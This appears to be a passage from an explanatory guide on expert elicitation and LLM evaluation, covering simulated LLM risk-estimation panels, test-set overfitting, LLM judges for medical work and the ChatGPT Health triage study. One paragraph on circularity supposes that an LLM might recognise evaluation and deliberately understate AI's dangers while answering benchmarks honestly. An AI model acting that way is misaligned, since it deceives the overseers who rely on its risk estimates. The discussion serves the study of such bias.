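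The last step is to combine the second-round answers. The mean fell from 72.5 to 37.5 between rounds, while the median stayed at 35. Using the median limits the effect of one person's misunderstanding, but if an outlier knows something the others don't, it also discards most of that knowledge.

### From separate estimates to a yearly loss

The research organisation SaferAI used IDEA to supply numbers for a model of cyber risk. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models, each for a different combination of attacker, target and method. Every model multiplies the four factors from the first section's example: attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage. The chance of success is itself a product, because the attacker has to complete every step:

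P(success) = P(*s*₁) × P(*s*₂ | *s*₁) × … × P(*s*ₙ | *s*ₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given that", so experts estimate each step on the assumption that the previous one succeeded. If three steps each have a 50% chance, the chance that all three succeed is 12.5%. If AI raises each step's chance to 60%, a relative increase of 20%, the overall chance rises to 21.6%, a relative increase of 73%.

The team first used incident reports, crime statistics and case studies to estimate every factor for attackers without useful AI. Then it asked experts what each factor would be if attackers had a hypothetical LLM that could reliably solve a given test task but nothing harder. With ten factors and five tasks, each expert had to give 50 estimates, each with a range and reasons. To reduce the work, the team skipped probabilities that were already at least 85% without AI.

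Monte Carlo simulation, which represents uncertain numbers by many random draws, combines the answers. Software first turns each expert's answers for a factor into a curve that peaks at the best guess and is as wide as the stated range and confidence imply. For quantities without a natural upper limit, the mean of this curve is

μ = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

where *m* is the best guess and *a* and *b* are the lowest and highest values the curve allows. If *m* is 20, *a* is 10 and *b* is 100, the mean is about 32. It is higher than the best guess because there is more room above 20 than below it. Multiplying everyone's best guesses would therefore understate the expected loss.

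The computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, multiplies them, and starts again. Many repetitions produce a spread of possible yearly losses. Using one expert per repetition preserves how that expert's estimates fit together. For example, one expert might expect 10 successful attacks a year costing $1 million each, while another expects 100 costing $100,000 each. Both expect a loss of $10 million. If the computer averaged each factor first, it would get 55 attacks at $550,000 each, or about $30 million, which neither expert expects.

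The models leave out some important connections. More criminals might try an attack if it became more likely to succeed, but in the models the number of attackers doesn't depend on the chance of success. The experts' ranges also reflect uncertainty about average damage, not variation between attacks, so the models may understate rare, enormous losses. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures for now.

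### Nine human experts and one scenario

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts SaferAI approached agreed to take part. They worked on only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment. They gave two rounds of estimates, with an online workshop in between. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting, ran the workshop and questioned the experts' reasons.

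The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues think this partly reflects real uncertainty about what advanced AI would do for criminals. Part of it may be arithmetic, because a probability can't go above 100% but the number of attackers can grow tenfold.

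They also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, as they might if they took their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation between width and distance varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts were therefore hardly less certain when their guesses were far from the average, though they may still have been right and the rest of the group wrong.

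Two experts' answers looked like mistakes. One expert's estimate was a third of the figure for attackers without AI, which the expert seems to have overlooked. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability on one factor. A facilitator can search for such patterns before the workshop and ask the experts about them.

SaferAI also relied on individual experts to review the figures for attackers without AI, and Murray and colleagues tested one of these reviewers. They sent him twelve probabilities, but had falsified three of them and their supporting reasons, changing 50% to 85%, 70% to 90%, and 90% to 25%. He disputed all three, and each time his comments were closer to the original figure.

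Any group can easily repeat this check, but results from one reviewer prove very little. He knew that some values might be false, which a reviewer normally doesn't. Someone who catches only half of such errors would still catch all three one time in eight. Murray and colleagues present only his comments on the falsified values, so a reviewer who objected to everything would have the same perfect score. Two of his objections were also mild. He thought the figures "a little high", which might not have persuaded a busy team to change 90% back to 70%.

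### Simulated experts at SaferAI

The nine scenarios together required thousands of estimates, too many for human experts, so SaferAI simulated experts by giving the LLM Claude Sonnet 4.5 five different descriptions of a cybersecurity specialist. SaferAI ran only one round of estimates because a second round hadn't noticeably improved them in early trials. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

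In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of those from the nine human experts on average, and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps compound because the model multiplies its factors. If three quantities are each half the human figure, the total is one eighth of the human total. In the full model, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger than the simulated experts', in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

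The simulated experts also differed less from each other. In some scenarios they gave much narrower ranges than the figures for attackers without AI, which made the results look too certain and also affected the means. For example, the earlier curve had a best guess of 20, limits of 10 and 100, and a mean of about 32. If a simulated expert keeps the best guess of 20 but sets the limits at 15 and 25, the mean falls to 20. AI then appears to make attackers over a third less effective, even though the best guess is unchanged.

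Something like this happened in two scenarios, where the models showed current AI reducing the total risk. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the narrow ranges and partly to the simulated experts' view that unreliable AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The second reason may be true, but the first is an artefact. Using the same kind of estimator for the figures with and without AI would help to avoid it.

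For some factors, the simulated experts predicted less help from a more capable AI than from a less capable one. This contradicts the question's premise that the more capable AI could also do all the easier tasks. Software can check for such contradictions.

### Tests with known answers

Lorenz and Fritz work at CISPA, a German research centre for information security. Their method, Scalable Delphi, uses LLMs for every role, including the facilitator. Each panel in their main tests had five simulated experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, all running on the same base model. Nobody can observe the quantities such a panel is meant to estimate, so Lorenz and Fritz looked for tests that any reliable estimator should pass.

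The first was to predict results that other researchers had already measured. Three cybersecurity benchmarks, or sets of test tasks, record how often various AI agents succeed. Lorenz and Fritz hid one result at a time, showed the panel the others with descriptions of the agents, and asked it to estimate the hidden one. In the table, a correlation of 1 means that the estimates rise and fall exactly in line with the true results, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Errors are in percentage points.

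| Benchmark | Correlation, GPT-5.1 | Correlation, Claude Opus 4.1 | Average error, GPT-5.1 | Average error, Claude Opus 4.1 | Error from guessing the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BountyBench | 0.97 | 0.95 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97 | 0.98 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91 | 0.93 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

These are good results, though the BountyBench correlations overstate the panels' skill. That benchmark mixes finding, exploiting and repairing software flaws, and agents are much better at repairing flaws than finding them. Guessing the average for each task type already gives a correlation of 0.79, and within a type the panels reached 0.71. The ranges were less reliable than the estimates, containing the true result in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The panels answered in a single round, so this test can't show whether discussion helps.

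Lorenz and Fritz next hid the names of the agents and the benchmark but left the numbers. The correlations fell to 0.30 on BountyBench (from 0.71 within task types), −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. Guessing near the average should produce a negative correlation, because hiding a high score lowers the average of the remaining scores. Most of the improvement came from restoring the agents' names, while benchmark descriptions alone barely helped.

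So the panels used the evidence, but they also depended on what the base model had learned about well-known AI systems. When the two models were asked to recall the Cybench results without any context, their errors were about three to four times as large as the panels', which suggests the panels weren't simply repeating published scores. An LLM may have much less background knowledge about an obscure machine or a rare drug.

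### Comparisons with human panels

Lorenz and Fritz then used LLMs to repeat three studies that had used human experts. In an earlier SaferAI study, two human panels had estimated how likely attackers were to complete one technical step with help from LLMs of different abilities. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first panel's by 5.0 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 4.1's by 12.8. The two human panels differed from each other by 16.6.

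GPT-5.1 was therefore closer to one human panel than the second human panel was. But GPT-5.1's estimates must have differed from the second panel's by at least 11.6 points on average (16.6 minus 5.0). Nobody knows which panel was right, so agreement with one is weak evidence of accuracy.

The second comparison used SaferAI's ransomware study. Fritz is an author of both papers, so the check isn't fully independent. The LLM panels' estimates were again close to the human medians for probabilities but not for counts. The next table gives the panels' final medians for the most capable hypothetical AI. Its last row is the product of the two rows above it, as a rough guide.

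| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Total attempts per year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

The two LLM panels' totals differ by a factor of about 19. Their written reasons don't explain the gap, since both mentioned the same limits, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but assumed very different amounts of growth within them. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates were far above the human experts' here, whereas those of SaferAI's simulated experts tended to be below them, so no standard correction for LLM errors would fix both.

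### Finding and repairing an ambiguous question

One item in the ransomware study shows how a group can refine an elicitation. The experts had to estimate the average ransom. According to their briefing sheet, 30% of victims pay, and the average payment among them is $550,000. The human experts started from $550,000. Four of the five GPT-5.1 panelists and four of the five Claude Opus 4.1 panelists started from $165,000 (30% of $550,000), which is the average over all successful attacks, including those where the victim pays nothing.

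The LLMs' mistake is somewhat understandable, because the sheet gave the amount conditional on payment, while the question asked about all successful attacks. The difference matters because a risk model may apply the 30% payment rate in another step. It would then count the rate twice and arrive at $49,500 per attack instead of $165,000.

One warning sign was that both panels' medians for the least capable AI were below $200,000, far less than the $550,000 on the sheet for attackers with no AI, so Lorenz and Fritz read the panelists' reasons. One GPT-5.1 panelist had written out the multiplication. Claude Opus 4.1 mentioned only "modest increases" in its written reasons, but the calculation appeared in its reasoning traces, the text a model generates before its final answer. An operator that wants to diagnose such faults should store both the written reasons and the reasoning traces.

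Discussion made the estimates worse in one panel. The simulated facilitator reported that one expert's estimate was notably higher than the rest. That expert was the only Claude Opus 4.1 panelist who had read the question as intended, but it cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000, explaining, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom." The corresponding GPT-5.1 panelist kept its estimate and suggested that the others were confusing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment. A facilitator should therefore explain in the summary how an outlier understood the question, so that the others can check their own reading.

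Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question to say that the amount was conditional on payment, and ran it again. These are the first-round medians in thousands of dollars.

| Panel | Least capable AI | Most capable AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human experts | 550 | 750 |
| GPT-5.1, original question | 180 | 220 |
| GPT-5.1, restated question | 575 | 700 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, original question | 175 | 575 |
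| Claude Opus 4.1, restated question | 575 | 1,000 |

All ten simulated experts now started within 6% of $550,000. But for the most capable AI (bottom right of the table), the original Claude Opus 4.1 median was 23% below the human median, and the corrected one is 33% above it. The original was closer because its starting point was too low, which partly offset a steep increase. Developers who judged the correction only by how well it matched the human median at that level would have rejected it.

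The researchers fixed the question and had the panel answer again, whereas Iyenghar's safety experts corrected ChatGPT's machine ratings until they matched the key. Repeating the whole ransomware study with a simulated panel took about 11 minutes per model and cost about $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Claude Opus 4.1. The human version can take up to a month of part-time work from each expert. A group can therefore test its questions on a simulated panel before asking its experts.

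### Updating an old assessment

In the third human study, from 2019, 22 specialists estimated how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets will add to sea level. For 2050 under strong warming, both LLM panels gave medians of about 65 mm, roughly half the human median of 120 mm. For 2300, the two LLM medians differed by a factor of 2.6. The study was published before the models' training ended, so their training data may have included it, but they evidently didn't reproduce its results.

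Lorenz and Fritz then added observations from after 2018 to the briefing and reran the GPT-5.1 panel. Its medians fell by 11% to 28%. For 2300 under strong warming, for example, the median fell from 1,178 mm to 941 mm. A new LLM run starts without the earlier answers, so it avoids the problem that people repeating such a task may cling to their old ones.

The new data covered 2018 to 2020 for Antarctica and 2018 to 2023 for Greenland, and put each ice sheet's contribution to sea level within about 0.2 mm of the earlier trend. Glaciologists would have to judge whether that justifies lowering an estimate for 2300 by more than 200 mm, and Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that the size of the change is right. GPT-5.1's training data may also have already included these observations, since it ran to September 2024 and the Antarctic data came out in 2023. In that case, the estimate may have fallen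 partly because the prompt made the observations prominent.

An operator that updates an assessment in this way should first run the old briefing several times to see how far the medians move by chance. It could also add irrelevant observations, which shouldn't move the medians.

### Missing truth, false consensus and circularity

A panel that predicts benchmark scores well may still be wrong about the number of future attackers. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 both did well on the benchmarks, but their estimates of attempted attacks differed by a factor of 19. Lorenz and Fritz accept that their tests only partly validate the method, but reply that human panels have the same problem. They add that the tests could at least have ruled out an estimator that ignores evidence or mispredicts known results.

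This reply justifies using simulated panels where the alternative is no estimate, for instance to decide which factors deserve more research, but it doesn't justify comparing a total with a safety limit. Stronger evidence could come from experiments like the one with novice hackers in the first section. Murray and colleagues want to register their predictions before such experiments, so that the results could prove the predictions wrong. Comparing two panels can't do that, because both may be mistaken.

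A panel of five simulated experts can also create a false impression of consensus. In the ransomware study, changing the persona but keeping the base model moved first-round estimates by 2.4 percentage points on average, compared with 4.8 points for changing the base model but keeping the persona. Discussion cut the difference between personas to 0.5 points but left the difference between base models at 4.4. The five personas in a panel therefore ended in nearly perfect agreement, but on a different estimate from a panel that used another supplier's model.

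Human experts also move towards the group, but less than simulated ones. By one measure, the spread among the human experts fell by about a quarter between rounds, while the spread within the Claude Opus 4.1 panel fell by about 60%. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between base models, rather than by the final spread. This is sensible and requires only a second run. It will probably still understate the uncertainty, because different companies train their models on much of the same text.

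Using an LLM to estimate the risks of AI is also circular, because the LLM is assessing systems much like itself. Jackson and colleagues warn that the estimates may be biased, and increasingly so as models become more capable and better at recognising when they are being evaluated. The bias could be unintentional. If all LLMs underestimate how much LLMs can help criminals, panels from every supplier will agree on a figure that is too low. SaferAI also used LLMs to rank one benchmark's tasks by difficulty, so the same bias could enter its risk models twice. Worse, an LLM might deliberately understate the danger of AI. The benchmark tests wouldn't necessarily reveal this, because the LLM could predict test scores honestly and still understate the damage.

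Few people understand both AI and the harm in question, so Jackson and colleagues don't rule out using LLMs. They call for careful validation, several methods side by side, and human oversight. Using models from different developers helps counter a bias specific to one company. It is also practical, since two downloadable models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, matched GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 on the benchmark predictions. Only human experts or experiments can expose a bias that all LLMs share. Human experts may also have a stake in the answer, but a group can ask them to declare it. For questions about sea level or children's doses, the circularity mostly disappears, but the other two problems remain.

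Officials may give even an accurate simulated panel less weight than a human one. A simulated panel also can't represent affected people, for the reasons given in the section on participants.

### Newer models

Newer models have replaced those in these studies, so the results may understate what a simulated panel can do now. AI models have improved quickly at general forecasting. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. In the latest comparison, Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a lead of 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion using a separate benchmark.

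A larger panel can do worse than a smaller one. According to Wilson, a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals, far worse than a team of the ten best bots. Four of the ten professionals also finished ahead of every individual bot.

These contests use questions whose answers are known within months, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, so forecasters can learn from their mistakes and organisers can pick the best forecasters. There will be no such answer for how many children per 1,000 would need hospital treatment after one adult dose. The clinic network could put that question to models from two or three suppliers. If their answers would all lead to the same decision, it could ask a few clinicians to check the reasoning. Otherwise, it should hold a proper IDEA panel.

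## Testing whether a revision is an improvement

The clinic network's developers have now worked through the 30 serious errors that version A missed in children's visits. They replaced the outdated dose table, passed stored weights on to the LLM and reworded the unclear question, while the operator bought more scales. The resulting version C flags 13 of the 14 missed visits that were unrelated to the scales. This was almost guaranteed, because the developers kept working until it did. They don't yet know how well it will do on visits they haven't examined.

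### Three sets of cases

To test a revision, the network needs three separate collections of cases. Developers work with the revision cases, which include the clinicians' correction records. They can read these cases, copy them into the prompt as examples and rerun them as often as they like, so a good score on them is weak evidence that the revision is an improvement.

Regression cases check whether old errors have come back. The set contains errors that one version made and a later version fixed, plus some ordinary visits that every version has handled correctly. The group adds cases but never removes one just because the system fails it. Version C should get nearly all of them right, and any failure needs an explanation. The percentage it gets right doesn't estimate performance in the clinics, because people picked many of the cases for being difficult. Running each case several times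 also helps. If a version gets a case right in 90% of runs, a single run will reveal the problem one time in ten, and five runs about four times in ten.

Held-out cases are a random sample of recent visits that nobody revising the system has seen. Only these cases, of the three kinds, can show how version C is likely to perform on new patients.

Information from held-out cases easily leaks into revisions. A child may visit three times in a month, and if the first visit is used for revision and the third is held out, the third isn't really new. The network should therefore keep each patient's visits together or, better, take the held-out cases from a later month. Clinicians can also carry information over, so anyone who labels held-out visits shouldn't then suggest new dosing rules. A single detail can be enough, as in Iyenghar's machinery prompts, which mentioned a protective device from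 the answer key.

### How repeated testing flatters a system

Suppose the developers write 20 prompts that are all equally good, each with a true accuracy of 80%. They test every prompt on its own random sample of 100 cases. The scores will differ by luck, with a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

The highest of 20 such scores is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning prompt will score about 87%. Its score will fall back to 80% on new cases. The developers may then look for a problem that arose after release, although there was none. With 1,000 cases per prompt, the winner would score only about 82%.

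Developers usually run all their prompts on the same 100 cases. Some cases are easy for every prompt and others are hard, so the scores tend to rise and fall together. If *r* is the correlation between two prompts' results on the same case, the winner's expected advantage is multiplied by √(1 − *r*). With a correlation of 0.5, the winner scores about 85%, and with 0.9 about 82%. But if the 100 cases happen to be easy, all 20 prompts will score too high, and comparing them won't reveal it.

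A shared test set also becomes less reliable the more developers reuse it. They see which cases failed, change the prompt and run the same cases again. Even if they see only the total score, they will keep the changes that raise it, including some that help only with these 100 visits. After 50 rounds, the prompt may contain a rule that fits one patient. A shared set can therefore overstate the system's performance less than separate samples do at first, but more after many rounds.

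The developers should choose their best prompt on the revision cases and then test only that prompt on the held-out cases. If it fails and they try again, they need fresh held-out cases, and they can add the old ones to the other two sets. Labelling fresh cases is expensive, so as a compromise, someone outside the team can keep the held-out cases and tell the developers only whether a version passed. The developers would still learn something about the held-out cases from each result, but less than they would from a list of errors.

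The network can compare an old version with a new one more reliably if it runs both on the same cases. Suppose it runs versions A and C on held-out visits that include 60 serious errors in children's visits. Version A finds 30 and version C finds 42. C catches 15 that A missed, and misses 3 that A caught. If the two were equally good, each of these 18 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either version, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 3 would occur less than 1% of the time. Version C is therefore very probably better at finding serious errors in children's visits. The network should also count version C's false alarms on the same visits, because the acceptance standard limits the number of flags.

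It is harder to tell whether version C is good enough. It found 42 of the 60 errors, exactly the 70% that the standard requires, but with so few errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 80%. The standard should specify in advance whether only the measured figure or the whole interval must be at least 70%. Under the stricter rule, version C would need to find about 49 of the 60 errors, or 82%, and the network would often reject systems that do meet the requirement. If the network collected 240 errors over several months, finding 76% of them would be enough.

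### Looking for missed cases

Under the standard, two clinicians label all 10,000 test visits, which few networks could manage for every revision. The clinicians could instead read all the flagged records and a random sample of the rest. The sample has to be large because missed cases are rare.

Suppose clinicians read 300 random visits that version A did not flag and find no serious errors. If the true share of missed cases is *q*, the chance of finding none is

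(1 − *q*)³⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when *q* is about 1%, so the 95% upper limit on *q* is about 1%. (When a sample of *n* records contains no missed cases, the limit is approximately 3/*n*.) Version A leaves 8,800 visits a month unflagged, so there could be up to about 88 missed cases a month even if the sample contains none. Since version A finds 400 errors, its sensitivity could be between 82% and 100%.

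Even this cautious conclusion would be wrong, because version A misses 100 errors a month. A random sample of 300 would contain none of those errors about 3% of the time, which is within the 5% chance of error that comes with a 95% limit. To show that a version misses no more than 20 errors a month, clinicians would have to read about 1,320 unflagged records and find no errors.

Clinicians can save work by reading a larger share of the records where missed cases are likely. Suppose 400 of the unflagged visits fell just below the threshold. Clinicians read a random half of them and find 20 serious errors, each of which represents 2. They also read 200 of the other 8,400 visits and find one error, which represents 42. The estimate is 40 + 42 = 82 missed cases. The 42 is very uncertain, since the clinicians could easily have found no errors or three, so reading more visits from that group would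 improve the estimate most.

Reading only the visits near the threshold would be a mistake. Clinicians would find many errors there, but they would miss any that the system scored far below the threshold, such as an adult dose for a child whose weight nobody recorded.

### Combining many LLM grades with few expert grades

An LLM can grade far more outputs than clinicians can, but it makes mistakes. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes how to use many easily obtained predictions and correct them with a small number of trusted measurements. For averages, the method is a version of what survey statisticians call the difference estimator.

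Suppose the network wants to know what share of its system's outputs contain an error. Let *f* be the LLM's grade for an output and *Y* the expert's, with 1 for an error and 0 for none. The LLM grades *N* outputs, and both the LLM and an expert grade a separate random sample of *n* outputs. The corrected estimate is

(average of *f* over the *N* outputs) − (average of *f* − *Y* over the *n* outputs)

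The second part is the LLM's average minus the experts' average, and subtracting it removes the LLM's bias. Suppose the LLM flags errors in 8% of 10,000 outputs. In a random sample of 400, it also flags 8%, or 32 outputs, but the experts find errors in 44, or 11%. The LLM's average is 3 percentage points too low, so the corrected estimate is 8% − (8% − 11%) = 11%.

The experts' 400 grades alone also give 11%. The LLM's grades are useful because they narrow the margin of error, which for a 95% interval is

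1.96 × √(*V*₁/*n* + *V*₂/*N*)

*V*₁ is the variance of the differences between the two sets of grades, and *V*₂ is the variance of the LLM's grades. In the sample of 400, the LLM missed 16 errors and wrongly reported 4, so the graders disagreed on 20 outputs, or 5%. *V*₁ is therefore 0.05 − 0.03² = 0.0491, and *V*₂ is 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736. The margin is about 2.2 percentage points.

For the expert grades alone, the variance is 0.11 × 0.89 = 0.0979 and the margin is about 3.1 points. Experts would need to grade about 750 outputs to reach 2.2 points without the LLM, so its grades save them roughly 350 reviews. If the network had used only the LLM's grades, it would have reported the wrong rate, 8%, with a margin of about half a point. Grading more outputs with the LLM would have narrowed that margin without correcting the error.

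A poor grader can make the estimate worse. Suppose the LLM still reported 32 errors in the sample but only 10 of them were real. It would have missed 34 and wrongly reported 22, and the margin would grow to about 3.7 points, wider than the margin from the expert grades alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a tuned version of the method that avoids this by multiplying every LLM grade by a number λ. Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 removes the LLM's grades. With a suitable λ, the estimate is never less precise than one from the expert grades alone.

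The basic method requires the expert sample to be drawn at random from the same population as the other outputs. If clinicians grade only outputs that looked suspicious, or last year's outputs, the correction may be wrong. Developers also shouldn't tune the LLM grader on the same 400 outputs that they use to correct it. The method corrects only the average, so the network can learn that about 1,100 of 10,000 outputs contain an error, but not which ones.

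When the network compares two versions, it needs expert grades for outputs from both. An LLM grader that is slightly lenient towards version A may be much more lenient towards version C, for instance because version C's explanations are longer.

### How well LLMs grade medical work

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), a study from Rwanda, gives good reason to worry about length. Five LLMs and local clinicians wrote about 3,000 answers to 524 questions that Rwandan community health workers might ask. Six other Rwandan clinicians graded the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, such as agreement with medical consensus, omission of important information and understanding of the local context. Pairs of clinicians discussed their scores until they were no more than one point apart. Five LLM judges then graded the same answers using the same criteria and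 a few examples of human scores.

The researchers decided in advance that an LLM judge would count as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if there was a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, met this condition on 4 of the 11 criteria, and a weighted combination of judges met it on 5. GPT-5 was too harsh on 8 criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on 8. An operator can use a few expert grades to correct a judge that is consistently too harsh or too lenient, but not one that hardly reacts to a problem. All five LLMs gave nearly every answer a perfect score for avoiding demographic bias, while the clinicians thought some answers were biased.

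When an answer was one standard deviation longer, the odds of a higher score rose by a factor of 1.2 with the clinicians, 2.6 with Claude and 3.4 with Gemini. The judges had explicit instructions to ignore length. Developers who revise a prompt to raise an LLM judge's scores may therefore end up with longer answers instead of better ones.

The LLM judges agreed with each other more than the clinicians did, but they agreed much less with the clinicians. Most of the judges also gave scores further from the clinicians' when they graded in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language, instead of English. But a clinician's grade cost about $9.17 per answer, at least 75 times as much as any LLM's.

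Williams and colleagues gave the LLM judges a simple prompt without Rwandan guidelines and did not try to improve it, so a better prompt might have narrowed the gap. They also point out that the clinicians' consensus may be wrong. The clinicians, most of whom had three years' experience, clearly favoured answers written by other people. The LLM judges had a much weaker preference, if any, for answers from their own model family.

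Researchers at the University of Wisconsin got better results on a narrower task. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) had LLMs grade summaries of patients' records against a nine-item scorecard, including accuracy, thoroughness and avoidance of stigmatising language. Seven physicians had already graded 200 summaries. The researchers used 160 to develop the LLM judge and held back 40 to test it.

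The best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini with five worked examples, reached an intraclass correlation of 0.82 with the physicians, where 1 means perfect agreement. The physicians reached 0.87 with one another. The LLM took 22 seconds per grade and cost about 5 cents, while a physician needed about 10 minutes. The 0.82 compares the median of seven physicians with the median of seven LLM runs, so an operator that wants this level of agreement should budget for seven runs, or about 35 cents.

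Letting several LLMs discuss their grades lowered the agreement to 0.77. In one example, the physicians' median score for a summary's organisation was 3. A single o3-mini judge identified an event in the wrong place and also gave it a 3. In the group, two judges praised the chronological order and gave it a 5, and the final grade was 5. Lorenz and Fritz's simulated experts converged in a similar way.

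UW Health, the university's hospital system, now uses the scorecard to monitor AI summaries. According to WisBusiness' *UW researchers build AI ‘judge’ to grade AI-written patient summaries* (2026), other health systems can get it free from Epic, the medical-records company whose staff helped build it. The scorecard identifies weak summaries but doesn't correct them.

These results are compatible with the Rwandan ones. The Wisconsin judge was given the patient's notes and could check the summary against them, whereas judging an answer for a Rwandan village takes knowledge that wasn't in the prompt. The two teams also measured different things. A judge can have a high overall correlation and still be useless on one criterion, which is why Williams and colleagues reported each criterion separately. Testing on 40 ordinary summaries can't show how often a judge would miss a rare but dangerous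 omission.

Clear categories seem to help LLM graders. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports 93% agreement between an LLM judge and physicians when both used the same four categories to grade answers to real patients' questions about surgery. For the clinic network, "Does the output compare the dose with the child's weight?" is probably a better question for an LLM grader than "How safe is this output?"

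### The ChatGPT Health test

A test's result also depends on which cases it contains and how the system has to answer, as a dispute about ChatGPT Health shows. OpenAI launched it in January 2026 to give consumers health information, including advice on how urgently to see a doctor. A few weeks later, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Medicine*) reported the first independent safety test of the tool.

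They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two forms, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results, for a total of 60 vignettes, or short case descriptions. They wrote 16 versions of each vignette, varying the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. For each of the 960 resulting prompts, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four answers: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had set the correct answers.

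Most alarmingly, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. It also told 65% of patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor. The 52% is 33 of 64 responses to only four vignettes.

| Emergency vignette | Under-triaged responses |
| --- | --- |
| Asthma attack, with test results | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
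| Diabetic ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| Total | 33 of 64 |

(Diabetic ketoacidosis is a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.) One of the journal's reviewers asked whether so few emergencies could support the paper's main claim. In the published *Peer Review File*, the researchers concede that the small sample limits the precision of their rates, but reply that the failures are unambiguous and could seriously harm patients. They also added four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction). All 128 of ChatGPT Health's responses to these were correct.

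The reviewer then made a second objection. The variations in race, sex and so on had mostly not changed the answers, so "the model isn't truly being stress tested 960 times". Statisticians have a formula for this. If there are *m* responses per vignette, and *r* is the correlation between responses to the same vignette, then *n* responses contain about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

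independent ones. In the table above, *r* works out at about 0.6, so the 64 responses are worth about six. They show convincingly that ChatGPT Health mishandled this asthma attack, but they say very little about emergencies in general. Adding the textbook cases lowers the rate to 33 out of 192, or 17%. That figure isn't the true rate either, because nobody drew the six conditions at random from the emergencies that people actually describe to a chatbot.

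*ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports that OpenAI objected to the test's format. Its spokesperson said the tool is meant for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for a single verdict on a single message. The spokesperson added that only a limited number of people had access and that the company was still improving the tool's safety. Pulse Today also reports OpenAI as saying that it continuously updates the model. Updates could change the 52% figure, which is a reason to repeat the test after each one.

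Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the objection about format in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not to ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region. They used both the original wording and a rewrite in a patient's voice. In some tests the models had to choose a letter. In others they could answer freely, and two LLM judges converted the answers into letters. The table shows how often the models under-triaged the four emergency vignettes.

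| | Choose a letter | Answer freely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original wording | 17% | 35% |
| Patient's wording | 21% | 50% |

All the free answers to the patient's wording that counted as under-triage were in the category "within 24 to 48 hours". But the models had usually told the patient to get help the same day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a home blood test was high. The judges had instructions to score only the main recommendation. A physician who reviewed two of these answers considered them safe, and doubted that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, needed an emergency department.

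So OpenAI was right that the format matters, though free answers did worse here than forced ones. The effect was reversed in an earlier experiment by the same group that used a different description of an asthma attack, so no simple correction for format would work in both cases. In that experiment, three of the five models recommended emergency care in at most 6 of 25 runs when they had to choose a letter, but in all 25 when they could answer freely.

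The replication has its own weaknesses. The models produced a new answer in each format, so the advice itself may have changed as well as the scoring. It also used the same four emergencies without the 16 variations. ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the four matching prompts, which is compatible with a very wide range of true rates. The researchers also tried a new triage instruction in nine configurations, and the best reached 90% accuracy, the highest in the study. They rightly call this preliminary, since the best of nine results on 60 vignettes is probably partly due to luck.

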